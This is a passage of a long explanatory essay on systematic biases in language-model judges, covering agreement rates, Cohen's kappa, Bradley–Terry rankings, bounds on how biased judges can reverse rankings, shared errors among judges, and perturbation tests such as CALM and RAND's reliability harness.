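# Systematic biases of language-model judges and why agreement rates hide them

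## How a language model grades answers and how its grades are checked

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. It receives a question, one or more answers and a set of instructions, and it returns a score or a preference. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It took hold in 2023 because much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key for a simple program to check against, and because human graders are slow and expensive. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Model judges now rank AI systems on public leaderboards. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes further uses in training, where judges label or filter the data a model learns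 from.

Developers usually vet a judge by checking how often it agrees with people. A judge can pass that check and still be biased towards the answer it reads first, the longer answer, the one with tidier formatting or more citations, or the one that resembles its own writing. How much a bias matters depends on how the judge's decisions are used and on what the agreement rate measures.

### From prompt to verdict

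*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The model must act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and write a short explanation before it decides. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, though GPT-4 still sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers traded places. The question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow these instructions. The model ends with its verdict, a letter in a fixed format (A, B, or C for a tie) that a program can read.

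In one case, researchers had GPT-4 judge two answers to a question about how much Benjamin paid for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but answer A gave $115 and answer B gave $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared B the winner. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without the answers, it got $280. They concluded that seeing the answers had caused the error. The verdict still counts in the data as a win for the system that wrote B.

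One remedy for questions of this kind is reference-guided grading, which adds a solution to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve ten maths problems in a separate step, then pasted its solutions into the judge prompt. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it. A judge's verdicts therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

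The bookshop example is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge compares two answers and outputs a preference. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, often from 1 to 10, or checks it against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Li and colleagues add list-wise judging, where the judge sees three or more answers at once. Scoring answers singly takes fewer judgments when there are many systems, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

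Pairwise comparison and separate scoring can also disagree. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers and also score each answer separately. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both kept picking winners. A pairwise win shows which answer the judge chose, but not how much better it was.

### From verdicts to a ranking

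The simplest summary of many pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins, with ties usually counted as half a win. A system with 110 wins, 30 ties and 60 losses has a win rate of (110 + 15) / 200, or 62.5%. The win rate depends on the opponents, so a system compared only with weak ones will look strong.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each system a single strength score. If system A has strength *a* and system B has strength *b*, then

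P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, and a gap of 0.51 gives 62.5%. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 62.5% of the time and B beats C equally often, the model predicts that A beats C about 73.5% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. *VisionArena* (2024) writes this as a logistic regression in which each comparison is a row with +1 for the system shown first, −1 for the system shown second and 0 for all others. Only differences between strengths matter, so analysts fix one system's strength at an arbitrary value. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set it to zero. Visitors to their website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the site's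 leaderboard comes from a fit of this kind.

The same arithmetic works when the votes come from models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current leaderboard built on the GDPval tasks. For each comparison, the company draws one of three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and labels the two submissions A and B at random. It then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, counting each tie as half a win.

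Giving each system a single strength is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted strengths implied. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the leaderboard's order. For rankings, the more serious limit is probably that the fit does not separate wins due to a judge's biases from wins due to better answers, so both raise a system's estimated strength.

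### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which may be human votes, expert ratings or known correct answers. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the verdict and label match. This rate is simple to read, but it can easily overstate how well the judge grades, because two raters who both say "pass" most of the time will often match by chance.

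Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here *p* is the observed agreement rate and *c* is the rate expected if each rater passed the same share of answers but chose them at random. Suppose a person passes 90 of 100 answers, a judge also passes 90, and the two match on 86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.22. If both had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

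Agreement can remain high after correcting for chance. On *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing professional tasks, the judge matched human raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge and the raters each passed roughly 70% of the criteria, so they would agree 57.6% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.91.

Kendall's tau compares rankings instead of single verdicts. It is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones score −1. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Two judges had a tau of 0.889, meaning two pairs in the wrong order, two had 0.667, meaning six wrong pairs, and one had only 0.167. These judges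 matched people poorly on single verdicts, with a median kappa of 0.217. Agreement on verdicts is a weak guide to agreement on rankings, and vice versa.

### The MT-Bench result

Zheng and colleagues first claimed that strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six systems answered them, from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted.

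They then computed agreement twice, with and without ties. For the opening questions the results were:

| Votes counted | Chance level | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, ties included | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| Only votes with a winner on both sides | 50% | 85% | 81% |

The results for the follow-up questions were nearly the same. The 85% that people remember is based on 859 of the 1,343 votes in the row above it. Leaving out ties removes the pairs that people found too close to call. It also removes every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, since those count as ties, so the 85% covers only pairs on which its verdict was consistent.

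The rate at which humans agree with each other is also a low benchmark for a judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. A judge that always picked the majority answer would therefore beat the human-to-human rate without judging any better than the group. The researchers treated the agreement between individuals and the majority vote as the real ceiling. With ties included, it was 81%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

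Agreement also depended on how close the two systems were in quality, rising from about 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A test set full of easy comparisons will therefore make any judge look better than it is.

Later checks work the same way, and their results vary. Patwardhan and colleagues report 66% agreement between their automated grader and experts, against 71% between experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates from 66% to 96% across 13 medical studies, with a median of 83%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) retested MT-Bench with 21 more recent judges and measured agreement of 79% to 85% but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51.

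They attribute that gap to chance agreement, which seems too simple. With the chance level of one third that they cite, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out items that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them, which probably explains much of the difference. The low kappas still show that these judges match people far less well when those items are counted.

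### How far to trust the labels

All these figures treat the human vote as the standard, but human votes contain mistakes. Chiang and colleagues took 160 Chatbot Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and asked graduate students to judge them again, checking facts with a search engine. These experts agreed with the site's visitors in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% or 90%, depending on the opponent. Some disagreements were legitimate because the question had no single right answer. Most of the rest occurred because visitors overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles with Llama-2-13B when visitors voted, and 87% and 89% when the two experts judged them.

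People also change their minds. When a vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. These results are consistent with voters having missed something at first, but also with GPT-4 arguing well whether or not it is right.

Grading against known correct answers avoids this problem, where such answers exist. JudgeBench, a benchmark with 350 items in areas such as maths and coding, uses labels for objective correctness. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o from 2024 matched 67% of those labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026 matched 96%. The same two models scored 83% and 85% against MT-Bench's human votes. The newer model's lead was 29 points on JudgeBench but only 2 on MT-Bench, which suggests that the human votes may now limit what agreement can measure.

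### Noise and bias

An agreement rate counts errors without regard to their direction. Suppose a system's answers deserve 7 out of 10 on average, and one judge randomly scores each answer a point too high or too low. Its average score will usually be within 0.2 of the true average over 100 answers, and within 0.02 over 10,000. A second judge scores every answer half a point too high. Its individual scores are more accurate than the first judge's, but its average is 7.5 however many answers it grades. Averaging reduces random errors, called noise, but does not remove judge bias, which is consistent error in one direction. For one system, judge bias equals the judge's average score minus the true average.

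Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of random variation. Yagubyan had each judge compare the same pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts departed from the pair's majority. Some of these departures may reflect position rather than chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. Eleven repeats were enough for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. But the majority vote only identifies the verdict the judge gives most often, which can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable judge of those they reran, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It was also the most biased by position, favouring one of the two slots in about 69% of comparisons.

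Comparing a judge's scores with reference labels can reveal a systematic bias, provided someone checks whether the errors run mostly in one direction. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts rated 69 records of an AI agent's work. The judge's scores differed from the experts' average by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the errors were about equal in both directions, leaving a net difference of 0.01. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 40% of the judge's scores fell within ten percentage points of a human grader's, close to the 47% for pairs of human graders. Yet the judge marked 6.4 points more leniently on average, and grading more answers would not reduce that difference.

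## Why high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking

A judge that scores every system 6.4 points too high still ranks them correctly. Rankings go wrong when the judge is more lenient towards system A than system B. The agreement rate can't show this bias, because a mistake in A's favour lowers it as much as a mistake in B's favour.

### A thousand comparisons

Suppose people and a judge compare systems A and B on the same 1,000 questions. They agree on 800 clear cases, of which A wins 390 and B wins 410. People split the other 200 cases, which are close, evenly between A and B, but the judge gives all 200 to A, perhaps because A writes longer answers.

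| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 490 | 0 |
| People pick B | 100 | 410 |

The judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000 cases, or 90%, which is more than the 85% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench. A's win rate is 49% by the human votes, which makes B slightly better, but 59% by the judge's verdicts. A's Bradley–Terry score goes from 0.04 below B's to 0.36 above it.

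More comparisons would not correct the 59% estimate. Its usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 points with 100,000, and both ranges exclude the true figure.

A judge that tosses a coin in every close case would match people on about half of them, so its agreement would also be 90%. But about 50 of its mistakes would favour A and about 50 would favour B, so A's win rate would stay near 49%. This judge and the one that always sides with A in close cases both have a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, and they differ only in the direction of their mistakes.

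### How much bias an agreement rate allows

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge can lean at a given agreement rate. Their analysis covers any evaluation in which each answer either succeeds or fails, whether success means a correct answer, a safe reply or a win over another system. For one system, three numbers describe how the judge's verdicts relate to the reference labels:

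- *b* is the system's true score, the share of items on which it succeeds according to the labels.
- *p* is the share of those successes that the judge also counts as successes.
- *q* is the share of the system's failures that the judge also counts as failures.

The judge's two error rates are therefore 1 − p, for successes it misses, and 1 − q, for failures it credits. Agreement and judge bias follow from them:

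agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term of the bias is the share of all items on which the judge gives undeserved credit, and the second is the share on which it withholds deserved credit. Their sum is the disagreement rate, and subtracting the second from the first gives the bias. If the terms are equal, the bias is zero however many mistakes the judge makes. If one of them is zero, every mistake shifts the score in the same direction, and the bias is as large as the disagreement rate. A judge with agreement *r* can thus overrate or underrate a system by as much as 1 − *r*.

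In the example above, A's true score b is 0.49. The judge marks all of A's wins as wins, so p is 1, and 410 of its 510 losses as losses, so q is about 0.80. The bias is 0.10, the largest possible at 90% agreement. Scores must also stay between 0 and 100%, so a system that truly succeeds on 95% of items can be overrated by at most 5 points. Overrating by the full 1 − r is possible only when b is no greater than r, and underrating by the full 1 − r only when 1 − b is no greater than r.

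A judge can score one system too low and another too high, and the two errors add up when the systems are compared. For example, a judge with 90% agreement on each of two systems could score the better one at 60% when its true score is 70%, and the worse one at 65% when its true score is 55%. Without further assumptions about the errors, a judge with agreement rate r is sure to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement and 30 points at 85%. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models commonly differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee their order.

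The agreement rate would also have to exceed 99% for each system separately. A single rate pooled over many systems, like the MT-Bench figures, is weaker evidence. If a judge reaches 96% agreement on each of nine systems and 86% on a tenth, the pooled rate is 95%, but the tenth system's score could be wrong by 14 points.

Dorner and colleagues also show that, with enough data, a judge will rank systems correctly if its bias for every system is smaller than half the smallest gap between any two of them. A judge with very high agreement would meet this condition, but so would a mediocre judge whose mistakes cancel out.

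### How a judge can reverse a ranking

The bound does not show how a reversal would happen, but Dorner and colleagues prove that it is inevitable in one setting. Each question has two possible answers, and the judge grades by answering the question itself and marking a system right when their answers match. Every system gets right all the questions the judge gets right, and some others.

When the judge's own answer is correct, every system matches it and earns credit. When the judge's answer is wrong, a system that makes the same mistake also matches and earns credit, because there is only one wrong answer to give. A system that answers correctly fails to match and loses credit. This gives

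judged score = judge's accuracy + (1 − system's true accuracy)

so each additional correct answer lowers a system's score. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a system with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95%, and a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85%. Any number of such systems would come out in exactly reversed order, and the judge's agreement with the true marks would be 80% for each of them. A better judge does not avoid the problem. One that is 97% accurate would score a 98% system at 99% and a 99% system at 98%. Its accuracy only narrows the range of scores in which the reversal can happen.

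The proof covers questions with two possible answers. When there are more, the judge and a system can give different wrong answers. If a system repeats the judge's wrong answer on a share *m* of the questions that both get wrong, the last term of the formula becomes *m* × (1 − true accuracy). The order still reverses if *m* is above zero and the same for all systems, though the false gaps between them are smaller. If *m* varies between systems, the order may or may not reverse.

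Strict superiority is also an idealisation. Dorner and colleagues defend it by citing earlier research, which found that when one classifier beats another on real data, it also gets most of the weaker one's correct answers right. I expect the way the judge grades to be the more important limit.

A judge that grades against its own answer key cannot give credit for a correct answer it did not find itself. If the judge reads the system's answer, it may recognise a better solution than its own, but a wrong answer may also mislead it, as in the bookshop example.

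Dorner and colleagues illustrate the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They replaced the official answer key with GPT-4's answers, which were 84% correct. With this key, they graded Claude Sonnet and fictitious improved versions of it, which they made by correcting Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking differed sharply from the true one.

A second test used only real models. Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for grading the top ten models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, as of July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal, though it did not fully reverse. Part of the change was inevitable because Llama 3 70B was itself one of the ten, as a chart in the 2025 conference version of *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* shows, and a model graded against its own answers gets full marks.

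*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 HELM questions. Each judge model's answers served as the key for grading the others. Judges overrated systems less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones because the models shared mistakes. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

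More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When judges overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones, the scores move closer together. This does not by itself reverse a ranking, but the order changes where the shift is uneven or large enough to outweigh a real difference between systems.

### How close real judges come to the worst case

A bound describes what could happen, and real judges may be far from it. Dorner and colleagues' own simulation is a good argument for this view. Their simulated judge gave the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, yet it ranked the systems almost perfectly.

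With four options, a system with a true accuracy of 80% matches this judge on about 51% of questions, and one with a true accuracy of 70% matches it on 46%. Both scores are far below the true accuracies, but the better system still ranks first, and with enough questions the 5-point gap is easy to detect. High agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking.

Results from real judges are also somewhat reassuring. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024) ranked nine systems using a range of judges, none of which agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Most of the judges' rankings still had a correlation above 0.7 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical order. *AudioJudge* (2025), which tested models that grade spoken answers, found that every judge preferred longer replies, yet the correlation between rankings stayed above 0.9. According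 to the paper, it stayed high because the preference mostly affected pairs of similar quality and helped no system more than the others.

Both reassurances depend on conditions that an agreement rate cannot confirm. The simulated judge's errors did not depend on which system it was grading. In the speech test, the preference for longer replies did no harm, but it would have favoured a system that habitually gave them. A bias confined to close pairs leaves the order of widely separated systems intact, but it can change the order of systems that are almost equal in strength. Such systems produce many close pairs, and people usually consult a ranking to learn their order. GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench fell to about 70% for closely matched systems, which leaves room for a bias of 30 points.

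Even a modest imbalance in a judge's errors, short of the worst case, can reverse a close ranking. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, and its mistakes favour A in 9% of cases and B in 6%. The errors favouring B offset an equal number favouring A, which leaves A's win rate 3 points too high. If the true figure is 49%, the judge's verdicts give A 52% and move it ahead. The theorem does not show that model judges usually rank systems wrongly. How far they distort real rankings is an empirical question, but an agreement rate is poor evidence that they do not.

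### When people share the bias

So far the human votes have counted as correct. If people share the judge's bias, agreement is misleading, because a more biased judge can agree with them more often.

Return to the 200 close cases. Suppose that careful experts would still divide them evenly, but ordinary voters are drawn to length and A's answers are longer. The voters pick A in 160 cases: all 100 that the experts would give to A, and 60 that the experts would give to B. Both groups agree on the 800 clear cases. Three judges would then get these results:

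| Judge's behaviour in close cases | Agreement with voters | Agreement with experts | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the experts exactly | 94% | 100% | 49% |
| Tosses a coin | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 96% | 90% | 59% |

The judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the voters most often but gives the worst estimate of A's win rate. A flawless judge would rank second in agreement. The voters' figure for A is 55%, so this judge not only shares their bias toward longer answers but exaggerates it.

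Exaggerating the voters' bias generally raises a judge's agreement with them. Voters here choose the longer answer in 80% of close cases. A judge that also chose it 80% of the time, but independently of the voters, would match them in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of close cases. A judge that always chose it would match them in 80%. A developer who selects judges or prompts for agreement with such voters may therefore end up with a judge that is more biased than the voters.

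Comparing a judge's preferences with a human baseline has a related weakness, because it cannot reveal a bias that the humans share. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to the study of the same name by Thakur and colleagues, compared answers in plain prose with versions in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Two people judged 30 pairs and preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of five model judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that, which the study counts as bias. GPT-4o's preference was close to the human one. The study suggests that this preference may reflect a real gain in readability, but the comparison would give the same result if GPT-4o and the two people shared an unwarranted taste for formatting. The sample is also very small.

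*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking labels that people and models produce together. When a person and a model agree, it assigns probabilities to two explanations, that the label is correct and that they share a bias, and updates these probabilities as further judgments arrive.

### When judges share errors with each other

Several judges that agree may seem to offer a way around unreliable human votes. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap with ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 identical errors. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

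effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is just under 5 here.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91% to 93% accurate on a sample of 400 answer pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

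Mistakes in the reference labels might explain some of this, because accurate judges will all appear to be wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For judges that are wrong on only 8%, a few faulty labels could account for a much larger share of the apparent errors.

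Shared errors also inflate statistical confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one group of answers was significantly better. Treating all ten judges' votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the sets from one category, compared with 52% when each comparison counted as a single observation. The difference was similar for factual questions but almost disappeared for maths.

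*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the same kind of overlap between judges of different designs. It compares language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On all seven datasets where people had rated answers on an ordered scale, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, against the 50% expected from independent errors. Some of this overlap may arise because the human raters followed rating conventions that the judges were never given. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did.

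A majority vote can reduce errors that judges make independently, but it preserves a bias that most of them share. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the majority verdict of five judges was no better than the best single judge.

### What kappa and repeatability add

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks from 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its agreement rate. They recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

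Much of that gap probably arises because the kappa includes ties and the agreement rate does not. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, a gap of 37 points. If both figures covered only items with a winner, and A and B won about equally often, chance agreement would be 50%. Kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.70, and the gap would be 15 points. By this estimate, about 22 of the 37 points come from including ties in only one of the figures.

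Two other results fit this explanation. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 66%, which is what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they included ties. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers with no ties in its labels, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is about what chance alone would produce. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of those labels, which implies a kappa of 0.88 if the two labels are balanced, and the reported kappa is 0.879.

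Correcting for chance is still worthwhile, provided that both figures cover the same items. But it does not reveal the direction of the errors, as we saw with the two judges that had a kappa of 0.80. A good kappa on one benchmark also does not carry over reliably to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 16th to fifth.

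A judge that gives repeatable verdicts can also be biased. Norman and colleagues identify Gemini 2.5 Flash as one example, along with Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reliability across repeated runs on MT-Bench was 0.988 out of 1, yet it favoured one of the two answer slots in 62.5% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 54%. The two models' agreement with people was 82.5% and 84.9%, which reveals little about how much their position biases differ. The researchers found that difference by showing each pair of answers in both orders.

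## How perturbation tests are built and when they mislead

In a perturbation test, the tester changes one feature that should not matter and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. The simplest version shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. Such a test can identify which feature sways the judge, often without new human votes. But it works only if the edit changes the intended feature and nothing else.

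### One answer pair and three edits

In a perturbation test, the tester chooses an item, changes one feature, and checks that the quality of the answers has stayed the same or changed in a known direction. The judge grades both versions, and the tester compares the change in verdicts with how much the judge's verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

One example in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), which is 11. Answer A names the method and shows the calculation. Answer B also reaches 11, but it uses the phrases "top numbers" and "bottom numbers" and never gives the general rule. Ye and colleagues treat A as the better answer. Suppose a judge picks A when A comes first.

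The first edit swaps the order of A and B without changing their text, so their quality cannot have changed. If the judge still picks A, position did not decide this pair. If it now picks B, which has moved to the first slot, it may prefer that slot or it may be inconsistent. Separating these explanations takes many pairs, because a slot preference produces changes that mostly favour the same slot, while random variation favours both about equally.

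The second edit pads B, which was already losing, without adding information, so the verdict should still be A. A switch to B would suggest that the judge rewards length. If the judge stays with A, the tester learns less, because the judge may ignore length, reward it too little to close the gap, or even penalize padding. To detect a penalty, the tester must pad A instead.

The third edit adds a citation of an invented textbook to B, with an author, a year and a page number. The fake citation doesn't support the arithmetic, so B is no better than before and arguably worse. If the judge switched to B, that would suggest authority bias.

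Each result also depends on how close the two answers' scores were before the change. Suppose a judge marks answers out of 10 and adds half a point for any citation. Adding a citation to answer B will always flip the verdict if A led by 0.3 points, but never if A led by a full point. The same bias can produce a flip rate of 0% or 100%, so flip rates from different sets of pairs are not directly comparable.

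### Separating an edit's effect from ordinary variation

Ye and colleagues built a framework called CALM that automates such tests for twelve suspected biases. They applied it to six models from 2024.

| Bias | What the test changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers |
| Length | The length of the worse answer |
| Authority | An invented book, quotation or web address in an answer |
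| Sentiment | A cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone |
| Fallacy oversight | Broken reasoning in the better answer |
| Compassion fade | Whether the judge sees the names of the models that wrote the answers |
| Bandwagon | A statement that most people prefer one of the answers |
| Distraction | An irrelevant remark, such as that one assistant loves pasta |
| Diversity | A statement about the writer's identity, such as being a refugee |
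| Chain of thought | An instruction to solve the question step by step before judging |
| Self-enhancement | Whether the judge wrote the answer it is scoring |
| Refinement awareness | Whether the judge sees the earlier draft of a revised answer |

The last two tests compare scores, and the chain-of-thought test compares accuracy. In the other tests, the judge gives a first verdict, then judges the pair twice more, once unchanged and once with the edit. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, or 100% minus the flip rate. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge sees the unchanged pair again. The consistency rate minus the robustness rate is a rough estimate of the edit's own effect.

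This subtraction can reverse a comparison between judges. When Ye and colleagues added invented citations, GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 13.5%. But with no change to the input, GPT-4-Turbo still changed 14.4% of its verdicts and Claude changed 8.5%. The citations therefore account for about 1 point of GPT-4-Turbo's changes and 5 points of Claude's. With only 150 pairs in the citation test, even the 5 points could be chance, though GPT-3.5's excess of 24 points is too large to be.

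The excess, averaged over six edits on pairs from preference datasets, ranged from 6.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo to 21.1 for GPT-3.5. A judge with a low average excess can still be very sensitive to one edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.6 points, but its excess was 30.5 when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer.

The tests of emotional tone show why it helps to apply an edit to both answers in turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall robustness rate was 66%, but it kept 97% of its verdicts when the worse answer was made emotional and only about 35% when the better answer was. If the rewriting had just made the verdicts more random, both figures should have fallen. The difference suggests a consistent penalty for emotional writing, which the 66% average hides.

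### Tests in which the verdict should move

A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass any test in which an edit should leave the mark unchanged. A set of tests therefore also needs edits that should change the mark.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that generates both kinds of perturbation. Paraphrases, extra blank lines and longer or shorter versions with the same content should not change the verdict. A "label flip", which rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the grading criteria, should change it. The tool also resubmits identical items to measure how much verdicts vary when nothing has been edited, and a human reviewer can correct or reject each edit before it goes to a judge.

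The researchers tried the harness with four benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which records how AI agents respond to harmful tasks. They edited 16 records to violate the grading criteria and 16 to meet them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the violations and 15 of the records that met the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 14 and 12, respectively. Each judge was right on 26 of 32 records, or 81%, but Claude's mistakes were mostly lenient and Gemini's mostly strict.

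The samples are too small to establish that these two models differ in this way. Claude's detection rate was 11 out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 86%. The other three benchmarks had only ten items per test. These results are better read as a demonstration of the tool than as a ranking of judges, although Dev and colleagues say Llama 4 Maverick tended to be the most reliable.

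The scoring rule can also make a perturbation test misleading. On a benchmark of student essays marked from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected score on only 40% of paraphrased essays. Yet its average error on the benchmark was 0.34 points, which suggests that many of its misses were close. And because the harness compares each score with an expected label, a judge that gives an essay 4 instead of 5 both before and after a paraphrase fails the test, even though the paraphrase did not change its score.

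CALM's fallacy test is ambiguous in a different way, because it is unclear which of two opposite rules produced its scores. Ye and colleagues scrambled the logic of the better answer in each pair and checked whether the judge now rejected it. They say they counted a changed verdict as correct, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 98.5% should mean that it almost always rejected the scrambled answer. But their general formula for robustness counts verdicts that stay the same, and under that rule the same score would mean that Claude almost never rejected it. Their table of bias impact subtracts the score from the consistency rate, which makes sense only under the second rule.

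### Counting changes in both directions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define bias as a change in the verdict caused by an irrelevant feature while the quality of the answer stays fixed. They argue that failing to notice a fallacy is therefore a judging error rather than a bias. For example, a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 has misread the quality of that answer.

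The benchmark JudgeBiasBench starts from pairs of answers that people have already compared, with 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. Seven of the biases concern style: length, cited authority, formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotion and needless detail. To test these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. To test gender and race bias, the benchmark puts a statement of identity before the better answer.

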